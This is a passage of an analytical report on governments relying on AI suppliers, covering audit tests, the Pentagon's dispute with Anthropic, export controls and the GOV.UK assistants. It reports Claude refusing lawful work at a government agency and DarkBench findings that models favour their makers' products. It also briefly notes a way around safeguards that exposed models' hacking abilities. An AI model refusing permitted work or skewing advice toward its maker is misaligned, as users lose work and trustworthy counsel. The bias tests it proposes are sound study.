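The three runs cover 3,000 applications. If each application uses 5,000 tokens and the supplier charges $10 per million, the bill is $150, plus the auditor's time. A consultancy couldn't do this at any reasonable price. Its staff would remember the first version of each case, and if a second team handled the changed version, a different result could come from the change of people rather than the changed fact.

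The test also avoids much of the secrecy that frustrated American buyers, because the auditor needs the system and the council's past cases but not the supplier's training data or methods. The council still needs a contract that allows testing and staff who can run the test. An agency with too few technical experts may not have such staff.

Finding no difference would not prove that the system was fair, because the system might recognise a hostel from an address that the auditor forgot to change. The test also can't show whether the 100 original referrals were justified, since a system can treat everyone alike and still be wrong about most people. *Bureaucratic Silences* points out that studying outputs is often not enough when an organisation's procedures also affect what happens. The extra 22 referrals may do little harm if council staff ignore most referrals, but the harm could be serious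 if staff stop payments as soon as a referral arrives.

### Withdrawn models and questions without a right answer

The auditor has to test the version of the model that the council used, which may no longer be available. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 to developers in February 2025 and withdrew it from them that July. Someone who appealed a year later against a decision made with such a model could read its logged answer, but nobody could rerun her case on that model.

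A government could require its supplier to keep each version of a model available until the deadline for appeals has passed. It could also choose a model it can download and store. Failing that, it could test every version before officials use it and keep the results, although nobody could then investigate a problem the tests had missed.

Policy advice is harder to check because it is a credence good, often with no right answer to score it against, whoever supplies it. If a model recommended building a railway in all of a thousand runs, an auditor would learn that its advice was consistent, but not whether it was good.

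An auditor can still test parts of the advice by checking that the references exist and that the costs add up. She can also ask the model about the railway many times, saying in half the runs that the minister supports it and in the other half that the minister opposes it. If the recommendation changes with the minister's opinion, officials should leave that opinion out of their questions and be suspicious of advice they got when they included it.

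Nobody can run that test on a consultancy afterwards. PwC's emails about Robodebt show that a partner agreed to add a point a senior official wanted, but not whether PwC would have included the point without being asked.

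## The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic

Testing an AI system has limited value if a government can't stop using it. In February 2026, the Pentagon decided to stop using Claude because it and Anthropic could not agree on what the military would be allowed to do with it. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude and took just over seven.

### How the dispute developed

Anthropic says it was the first company to put a leading AI model on the government's classified networks, in June 2024. A year later, it was one of four American companies to win Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

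The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. Anthropic's terms of use barred customers from using Claude to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or build autonomous weapons. The Pentagon instead asked for wording that permitted "all lawful uses", according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026).

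Anthropic's chief executive refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), giving a different reason for each exception. He argued that AI was not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary. He opposed mass domestic surveillance on principle, because AI can combine the location and browsing records that the government may legally buy into a picture of anyone's life. He said the Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop the limits. He called these threats contradictory because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

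The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, WFMD reported. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label keeps a company's products out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, and the government normally reserves it for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March under two laws.

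In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that the law allowed a ban only on Claude's use in Pentagon contracts, not in contractors' other business. He also offered to keep supplying Anthropic's models at nominal cost, with help from its engineers, until the Pentagon had replaced the models.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon's main argument is that it can't depend on a supplier that might refuse in the middle of an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*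 (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic says its Pentagon contracts never included either of the two uses and that, as far as it knew, its exceptions had not affected any mission. Amodei also wrote that the company had never objected to a particular military operation, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence Steptoe describes. Other parts of the Pentagon's case were weak. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after installing it.

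A fear of refusals is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a poorer reason to bar defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes one of the government's measures as such a ban. Seventeen former national security officials argued that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

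### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the ban while the case continued, but delayed her order for a week so that the government could appeal, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). On 27 August, she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. She wrote of the government's evidence, "The record is slim." According to MeriTalk, she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

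The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe explains that the law in the California case requires the supplier to have a bad motive, but the majority in Washington held that the second law does not, and that it was enough that the Pentagon could reasonably see Claude as a risk. The dissenting judge thought both laws required a bad motive.

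On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and it was still pending that month. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

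Goodwin and Salem report that the administration later let federal agencies outside the Pentagon continue using Anthropic's products, although Lin's orders may have left it little choice. On 1 December, Anthropic made its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, available to approved security teams in the American public sector through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

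The Pentagon's own position was less clear. In October it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But when CNBC asked on 20 November whether it used Claude at all, Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, answered, "Not for sort of war activities." He also excluded supply-chain work and the uses that Anthropic refuses (Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces the interview). His answer does not rule out other uses, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

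### Why the Pentagon couldn't just cancel

The Pentagon reached Claude largely through other companies' products. One is the Maven Smart System, its main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir operates. Analysts use Maven to find satellite images and drone footage, and the system then passes material to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reposted by MyJoyOnline, describes this arrangement. Microsoft also builds Claude into Copilot, and Amazon offers it through its Bedrock platform.

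Cancelling the contract with Anthropic therefore did not remove Claude. The Pentagon had to find every product that used it and get each supplier to change its software. Somebody then had to adjust the software's prompts, because prompts written for one model may work badly with another. Each replacement also needed testing and approval for classified use.

Most of this work may go quickly while a small part takes months. Suppose a platform uses a model for 200 tasks, and a replacement does 180 of them well without any changes. The department can soon announce that it has moved 90% of the tasks, but it can't switch off the old model until the other 20 work, and those need new instructions and repeated tests.

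Anthropic also sells a programming tool, Claude Code, and Goodwin and Salem point out that nobody can readily identify the code it writes. Even a contractor that never used the tool would have to vouch for every outside component in its software. This makes compliance with a complete ban almost impossible to verify, but the code does little to keep a government dependent. Once finished, it runs without Claude and carries no risk of a refusal during an operation. It would be a serious concern only if the government suspected Anthropic of planting faults in it.

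Goodwin and Salem take the six-month phase-out as a sign that the security concern was not genuine, but it could equally be a sign of dependence. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Trump's order, and a military that thinks a tool is risky may still find it more dangerous to remove it at once.

### Four reasons to stay, compared with a consultancy

Technical integration was the most visible obstacle to the Pentagon leaving Anthropic. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official at Georgetown University, told the BBC that AI systems "are not just plug and play" and can be painful to remove. A consultancy that gives advice is easier to leave, because its work ends with a report and no other product depends on it. But one that builds and runs a department's software can be as hard to remove as an AI model, and perhaps harder, since the department may have to replace the whole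 program instead of one part.

**Staff habits** seem to tie officials to AI more than to a particular supplier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who pays for Claude at home and does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil does not allow AI agents or inbox access, restrictions that a different model would not remove. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, though he was defending his own department's decision.

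Changing AI supplier is probably easier than changing consultancy, at least when it comes to replacing knowledge of the institution. The consultant in the Finnish finance ministry knew the ministry better than its managers did, and a new consultant would have taken years to learn as much. A new model can receive the same files and instructions as the old one on its first day. Giving up AI altogether would be harder than giving up consultants, because officials use AI every day for small tasks.

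**Data and security approvals** slow down any new supplier to a classified network. When Vincent reported in September, the military versions of ChatGPT and Grok had only recently come online on GenAI.mil. Replacing a consultancy on secret work is probably easier, because its competitors often already have staff with security clearance. The Pentagon could at least replace Claude without moving its intelligence to a new platform, because the data was organised in Maven. Replacing Palantir would probably have been much harder, and none of the Pentagon's new contracts with AI suppliers reduces its dependence on Palantir.

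**A lack of equal alternatives** was a small problem for most work. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that Amodei said in November that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Cybersecurity may have been an exception. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon staff kept using Anthropic's Mythos models throughout the dispute, and Michael himself called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May. Organisations in a pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July, but unwire.hk notes that Anthropic did not publish how severe they were or how many were fixed.

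Governments also have many consultancies to choose from, but they can't easily tell whether another would do better, because consulting advice is a credence good, meaning its quality is hard to judge even after purchase. A buyer of AI is better placed in this respect, because a department can send the same 500 requests to two models and compare the answers before committing to one.

### How quickly the Pentagon switched

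Signing new suppliers took far less time than removing the old one.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since Trump's order |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and OpenAI announce a deal | 27 February | 0 |
| Pentagon has agreed to use xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems | 1 May | 63 |
| Michael says about 90% of the classified work has moved | 10 September | 195 |
| Pentagon says it has ceased using Anthropic's products | 5 October | 220 |

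Officials and outsiders disagree about the later stages. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources, who included former defence officials and contractors, said the Pentagon was still using Claude the week before its October statement, including in operations against Iran. Some of these sources may have known only about their own part of the department, and Michael had a political interest in a fast result.

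Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS in October that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Palantir sells Maven to the Pentagon, so one would expect him to say this, but there is also no public evidence of a serious failure.

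The episode therefore counts against the strongest claims about lock-in to AI suppliers. A locked-in buyer would have accepted Anthropic's terms, but the Pentagon left during a war, even though its staff regarded Anthropic's model as a critical tool. A smaller buyer might not be able to leave. The Pentagon could offer rival suppliers enormous contracts, and Anthropic had promised to help with the move. Another supplier might raise its price as soon as a ministry said it was leaving.

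Michael concluded that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever one thinks of the dispute. A second supplier is useful even though Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. This overlap makes one model a weak check on another, but probably also a better substitute for it. The department would have to keep testing both models on its real work, because a second model that isn't connected to Maven would take months to bring into use.

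### A supplier that limits what the government may do

A consultancy can turn down a job it finds objectionable, and the government can hire another firm. After delivering a report, the consultancy has little say in how the government uses it. An AI supplier's terms, by contrast, apply to every request for as long as the government uses the system. The supplier can also train its model to refuse some requests, so the model may refuse an official's lawful request that nobody at the supplier has considered.

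Anthropic describes its limits as two narrow exceptions, but Michael told CNBC that the terms also ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Terms that broad would exclude much of a defence contractor's work.

The Pentagon may still face limits on how it uses AI if it changes supplier. OpenAI published principles in July that bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This published list is longer than Anthropic's. The Pentagon may have found OpenAI's wording easier to accept, or it may have cared more about who decides whether a particular operation violates the limits.

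Some people would welcome a supplier that refuses to help with mass surveillance, and the former officials warned that punishing Anthropic could discourage other developers from adopting safeguards. But a company's terms are unreliable protection for the public, because the company can change them and the government can buy from another supplier. Goodwin and Salem suggest that Congress bar contractors from supplying AI for these two purposes. Congress has already restricted government purchases from certain Chinese companies, in the defence authorisation act for the 2019 fiscal year. A law would also give the Pentagon more certainty, since every supplier would work under the same rule and none could change it during an operation.

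### When another country cuts off access

Governments outside the United States face a danger that the Pentagon did not, which is that the American government can restrict their access to American models. On 12 June 2026, the American Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. Reports suggest that the department acted because of a way around the models' safeguards that exposed their hacking abilities.

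In *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper released before peer review, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) use this case to examine what they call dependent states, meaning every country except the United States and China. Government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Anthropic restored international access to Fable, the more widely used model, on 1 July, so the interruption lasted less than three weeks. The order also covered only the company's most advanced models, and some customers could presumably use older ones or a competitor's. Still, Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the United States acted without published criteria and at first made no exception for allies.

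An ordinary contract offers little protection, because the supplier is obeying the law of its own country. Buying from two suppliers doesn't help much if both are American and the order covers both. A foreign government could also use sanctions to stop a consultancy from working for a client, but much of the consultancy's staff usually lives in the client's country. They would keep their knowledge, and the client might be able to hire them directly, which it can't do with a model that the supplier has switched off.

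Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. European countries had been US allies for decades, but they built their own system, Galileo, because they could not fully trust an assurance that access would continue. Most countries would find it harder to build their own leading AI model, since the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run such models.

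### Running a model without its supplier

A government that can't train its own model can download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numerical values that make it work. Anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and the developer can't withdraw or update it. This protects the government from unwelcome changes to the developer's terms and from foreign governments' orders to the developer.

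The best open-weight models are useful but weaker than the leading closed ones, at least in cybersecurity. In July, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. Across 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the most capable closed models did so about 20 times on average. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so a government using the ordinary versions might notice a smaller difference. These tests are also weak evidence of how well Kimi K3 would summarise a consultation or draft a letter.

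Kimi K3 is also expensive to run. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the values it learned in training), which would take 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each. That requires a group of specialised computers and people to maintain them. Many governments would hesitate to use a Chinese model for sensitive work, and China could stop its companies from publishing later versions. Governments could still run the copies they already had, but those would fall further behind newer models each year.

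A ministry could therefore rent a stronger model for most work and keep a downloaded one for tasks that can't wait three weeks, such as processing urgent benefit claims. It would have to send the downloaded model some real cases every month. Otherwise, it might discover only in an emergency that the model no longer worked with its other software.

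## Supplier staff in the building of the GOV.UK assistant

A government that rents an AI model often deals with the supplier's staff as well as its software. In January 2026, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced that Anthropic would help it build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. Anthropic's engineers would work beside civil servants at the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the site. The project tests the claim that using AI avoids a revolving door between government and its suppliers, since a supplier's employees can still look for government jobs and cultivate ministers.

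### A pilot with an estimated value of £0

The assistant is for people looking for work. According to Anthropic, it gives career advice, helps people find training and directs them to the right services. It also remembers earlier conversations, though users control what it keeps.

DSIT advertised the work in August 2025. The tender, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), gives an estimated value of £0 for a year's work, with a possible extension to April 2027. DSIT seems to have expected the supplier to help for free, though the signed contract may differ.

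A supplier might run a pilot for free because it could win a larger contract later. In DSIT's *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025), an earlier notice to possible bidders, the department planned to follow a successful pilot with a national service in 2026/27. As an invented example, suppose a supplier spends £500,000 on engineers for a free pilot, and this raises its chance of winning a £20 million national contract by 15 percentage points. If a fifth of that contract is profit, the improved chance is worth £600,000 on average, which is £100,000 more than the supplier spent.

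The British arrangement resembles the lowballing that Mazzucato saw on Italy's recovery panel, because Anthropic's engineers could learn what GDS finds difficult, what it wants next and what a rival would have to match. But it was more open than the Italian one, because DSIT invited competing bids, announced that a larger contract might follow, and planned points at which it could stop.

DSIT also wanted companies with their own language models, and it told AI consultancies that the early work was not relevant to them unless they joined another bidder. This gave officials direct access to the people who make the technology. But Anthropic's engineers are unlikely to recommend Google's model, whereas a consultancy could in principle recommend any company's.

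### No published evaluation

On 16 March 2026, Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told parliament that GDS was running the pilot and would finish it soon. He said the final report would consider accuracy and value (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). There is no public record of an evaluation or a launch since then.

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT, the department that commissioned the assistant, in his first week as prime minister, according to Ball's *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (July 2026). Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that GDS moved to the culture department. Biometric Update's *UK gov’t proceeding with GOV.UK and private sector digital ID plans* reports that the new government said it would keep the GOV.UK app, but that doesn't settle the assistant's future. The UK government's digital roadmap includes a separate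 jobs and careers service for England, planned for October 2026, which would offer much the same personalised advice.

Before the reorganisation, DSIT had a possible conflict of interest because it contained both GDS, which worked with Anthropic, and the AI Security Institute, which tests Anthropic's models. The reorganisation moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, away from GDS. But the Cabinet Office also took over promoting AI across the public sector, so the institute still shares a department with people who want adoption to succeed.

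### Whether civil servants could run it alone

Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to "independently maintain the system". If that happens, the engineers will have reduced the government's dependence, much as the consultant in the Finnish finance ministry taught a director enough to end the arrangement.

When the assistant gives a jobseeker bad advice, its maintainers have to find the cause, change the instructions and check that the change hasn't made other answers worse. They also have to adapt the system when Anthropic retires a model. GDS could test whether its staff can do this by sending the supplier's engineers away for a month, introducing ten faults and asking the remaining team to fix them. The team should also try replacing Claude with another company's model, because Anthropic has the least reason to teach them how to do that.

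Teaching civil servants to maintain a system built on Claude would also make them more attractive to Anthropic, whose London office is expanding in applied AI and policy. Road costs in California rose when experienced engineers retired, and GDS could likewise lose its independence from its supplier if the people it had trained left.

### People who change sides

Several people have already moved between AI companies and governments, in both directions.

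| Person | Government role | Company role | Date of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), then the prime minister's AI adviser | Previously at OpenAI | 2023, then 2025 |
| Shyam Sankar | Part-time officer in the US Army Reserve | Still chief technology officer of Palantir | June 2025 |
| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister until July 2024 | Adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft | October 2025 |
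| George Osborne | Chancellor of the Exchequer until 2016 | Leads OpenAI's work with national governments | Announced December 2025 |
| Caroline Zier | Previously at the Pentagon | Leads OpenAI's work on limits to military use | By 2026 |

None of these moves is known to have changed a government's decision. Sunak had left office before the British government signed its first agreement with Anthropic, in February 2025, and his appointment became public after bids for the assistant had closed. Sankar's position is the most awkward because he serves in a military that buys his company's products, but the Pentagon was already using Palantir's Maven platform when he joined the reserve.

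The lack of proof is only mildly reassuring, because an official can treat a supplier gently in the hope of a job without writing it down or discussing it with the supplier. A waiting period before officials can join a company they have dealt with would reduce the temptation, whether the company sells advice or AI. This rule is harder to apply to engineers than to ministers, because a government that makes engineers wait a year for their next job may struggle to recruit them.

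Governments also need some of these people. Margetts and Dunleavy (2024), in *The political economy of digital government*, describe how decades of outsourcing left American, British and Australian agencies with few staff who could even act as informed customers. After failures exposed this weakness, American and British leaders brought in experts from Silicon Valley. Margetts and Dunleavy interviewed more than 45 officials and technology leaders, and trace governments' enthusiasm for AI to Silicon Valley companies and their ways of working. This is better evidence of influence than any entry in the table, but it concerns officials' outlook over a decade rather than a particular purchase.

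### Paid-for experts and cheap licences

A company can also influence a government by funding specialists who aren't the company's employees. Meta gave $1 million for a group of AI specialists to spend a year building tools for British public services, according to DSIT's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*. The group includes Armin Mustafa of the University of Surrey, Angus Williams of the Alan Turing Institute, Shan Luo of King's College London and Frank Soboczenski of the University of York. Their projects include image-analysis software to help councils decide which roads or structures to repair first.

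The fellows come from research institutions, and the Turing Institute runs the programme. They will publish their code, so another team can inspect it or take it over. Meta may still benefit if public bodies get used to building on the models it has released for anyone to download. This gives Meta an opportunity for influence, but there is no evidence that it chose the projects or that a department bought something because of them.

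Discounts are a more direct way to win customers. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered American federal agencies a year's use of their products for $1, and Google charged less than 50 cents. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a 40% discount for government customers, according to its *Partnerships*. If the normal price were $500 per person per year (an assumption), an agency with 1,000 staff that had built its routines around a $1 product would pay $300,000 a year after this discount.

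Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration came between the offers and the change, so this was not simply a case of a supplier making customers dependent and then raising the price. The offers also don't show how many agencies would have bought the products anyway. They almost certainly led some offices to try AI sooner, as intended. Allocating licences at random could show whether the offers also led to later purchases.

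During the same dispute, Anthropic promised $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The gift might improve the company's standing with officials, but there is no sign that it helped the company win a contract or improved its position in court.

Agreements without a price can be harder to assess than discounts. Britain has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Cohere, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The minister Kanishka Narayan, asked whether three of these memoranda included measurable deliverables, replied that they support cooperation with industry and referred to the published texts (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Without measurable deliverables, parliament can't easily tell whether the government or the companies gained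 more.

### Advice that favours the model's maker

A model's answers could favour its maker without any employee intending it. Developers write a great deal about their own products and often train their models to answer questions about them. The training data may therefore describe the maker's product in detail but cover a rival's only through old web pages. If an official asks the model which supplier to choose, the product with the fuller description may seem better.

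There is some evidence that models favour their makers. In 2025, Kran and colleagues published DarkBench, a set of 660 prompts that test for six kinds of manipulative behaviour in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Google. Some of the models showed brand bias, one of the six kinds, by favouring their own developer's products. However, the researchers tested models from 2024 or earlier, did not ask about government purchasing, and used other language models to score the answers.

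Before asking a model for advice on suppliers, a department could run a more relevant test by putting the same 200 purchasing questions to models from four suppliers. The comparison is needed because a model that recommends its maker isn't necessarily biased; the maker may have the best product. If supplier A's model recommends A 90 times, while each of the others recommends A about 60 times, the extra 30 recommendations need an explanation.

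The officials could then swap the suppliers' names in the bids and leave everything else unchanged. If supplier A's model still prefers A when A's name is on a rival's offer, it is responding to the name. If it still prefers A's original offer under the rival's name, its preference probably has a better basis.

The comparison between models is less useful for questions about how to regulate AI, because all four models come from companies that the regulation would affect and might share a preference for rules that suit large developers. Officials could instead describe to a model two rules that protect the public about equally well, one costly to the model's maker and the other costly to its rivals, and see which it recommends. Until someone has tested a model this way, officials would be wise to trust its advice on AI regulation no more than a submission from its maker.

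A consultancy has the same conflict of interest when it advises on how much consultancy to buy, but officials can see its name on the report. A department that uses a chatbot built into another company's software may not know which model wrote the recommendation.

### What the government built itself

GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about government guidance, is a different product from the jobseekers' assistant. GDS staff developed it themselves instead of relying on a supplier's engineers, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025).

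When someone asks GOV.UK Chat a question, its software searches official guidance for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer based on them. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) calls this retrieval-augmented generation. This method lets a government control what the answers are based on, even though an outside company made the model.

GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions in two public pilots. Accuracy in internal tests rose from 76% to 90%. The other 10% of answers are not all false, because incomplete answers also count as inaccurate, as Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* explains.

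GDS officially launched the tool in the GOV.UK app in May 2026. Hargrove (2026) reports in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* that it had handled more than 15,000 questions since a quiet release in March and was performing as well as it had in the recent pilot. At 90% accuracy, about 1,500 of those answers would have fallen short in some way.

GDS owns most of the tool but not the part that writes the answers.

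| Layer | In GOV.UK Chat | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | About 80,000 pages of guidance | The government |
| Search and instructions to the model | Software that GDS develops | The government |
| Tests | GDS's checks of answers against official guidance | The government |
| Interface | The GOV.UK app | The government |
| Language model | Claude | Anthropic |
| Cloud service | Amazon Bedrock | Amazon |

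Owning the tests may be the most valuable of these. GDS tried OpenAI's models before it moved to Claude, and with its own tests it can compare the next model without relying on the vendor's figures. If a supplier owned the tests, GDS would have to rebuild them before it could tell whether it was safe to leave.

A department can make the rented model easier to replace by buying access through a service that offers many suppliers' models. In October 2025, DSIT signed a £104,000 contract for a year's access to one such service, OpenRouter (DSIT, *API Access OpenRouter*, 2025). Some departments go further and run models on systems they control, though another organisation has usually trained those models. *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025) describes this approach at the Department for Business and Trade.

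The cloud layer may be harder to replace. In 2023/24, 95% of British public bodies spent money with the largest cloud companies, according to The Next Web (2026). A parliamentary committee's report warned in July 2026 that Britain might not be able to count on access to American technology, including AI models (summarised in eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*). GDS's ownership of the other layers would shorten an interruption in access but wouldn't prevent it.

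### When the market overtakes an in-house tool

In-house tools can also become obsolete. In January 2025, the government launched a set of them called Humphrey. By May 2026, DSIT had closed four of its AI pilots. Redbox summarised policy documents and prepared briefings, Parlex searched parliamentary debates, Caddy helped advisers at the charity Citizens Advice, and Medguard supported pharmacists. Murray said "several" of the pilots had been overtaken by widely available products, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026).

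Closing Redbox was probably sensible if a commercial assistant could summarise documents equally well, because Redbox's developers could then work on something the market doesn't provide. This argument is weaker for a specialised tool such as Medguard, unless a commercial product does the same job for pharmacists. DSIT kept Extract, which digitises old planning documents, and Consult, which analyses responses to public consultations. Both do work specific to government.

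The closures still risk weakening the government's ability to judge what it buys. People who have built a tool are better at judging a supplier's claims about a similar one, and they may object to a poor purchase, as internal consultants in English hospitals seem to have done. DSIT planned to move its developers to problems in areas such as housing and education, which would preserve their knowledge. But it also paused the strategy that was supposed to set out when departments should build and when they should buy.

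Councils have less choice, since few could afford a team like GDS. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 policymakers, practitioners and people from charities about the use of AI in British local government. One said councils were "at the mercy of vendors", who might not make requested changes promptly. Another said a small number of specialist suppliers wanted to add their own AI to their products and charge councils for it. The interviewees came partly from the researchers' own networks, so their experience may not be typical.

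Some council staff use ChatGPT rather than wait for a suitable tool. Interviewees described colleagues secretly pasting confidential case notes into it, and one reported that well over 1,000 users a month reached it through a council's network. Such a council already depends on an AI supplier, but has no contract with it, hasn't tested its product and has no say in what happens to the data. Central government could help by letting councils use the tools it builds. For example, councils hold many of the old planning documents that Extract digitises, and with a shared version they wouldn't each have to negotiate with a supplier alone.
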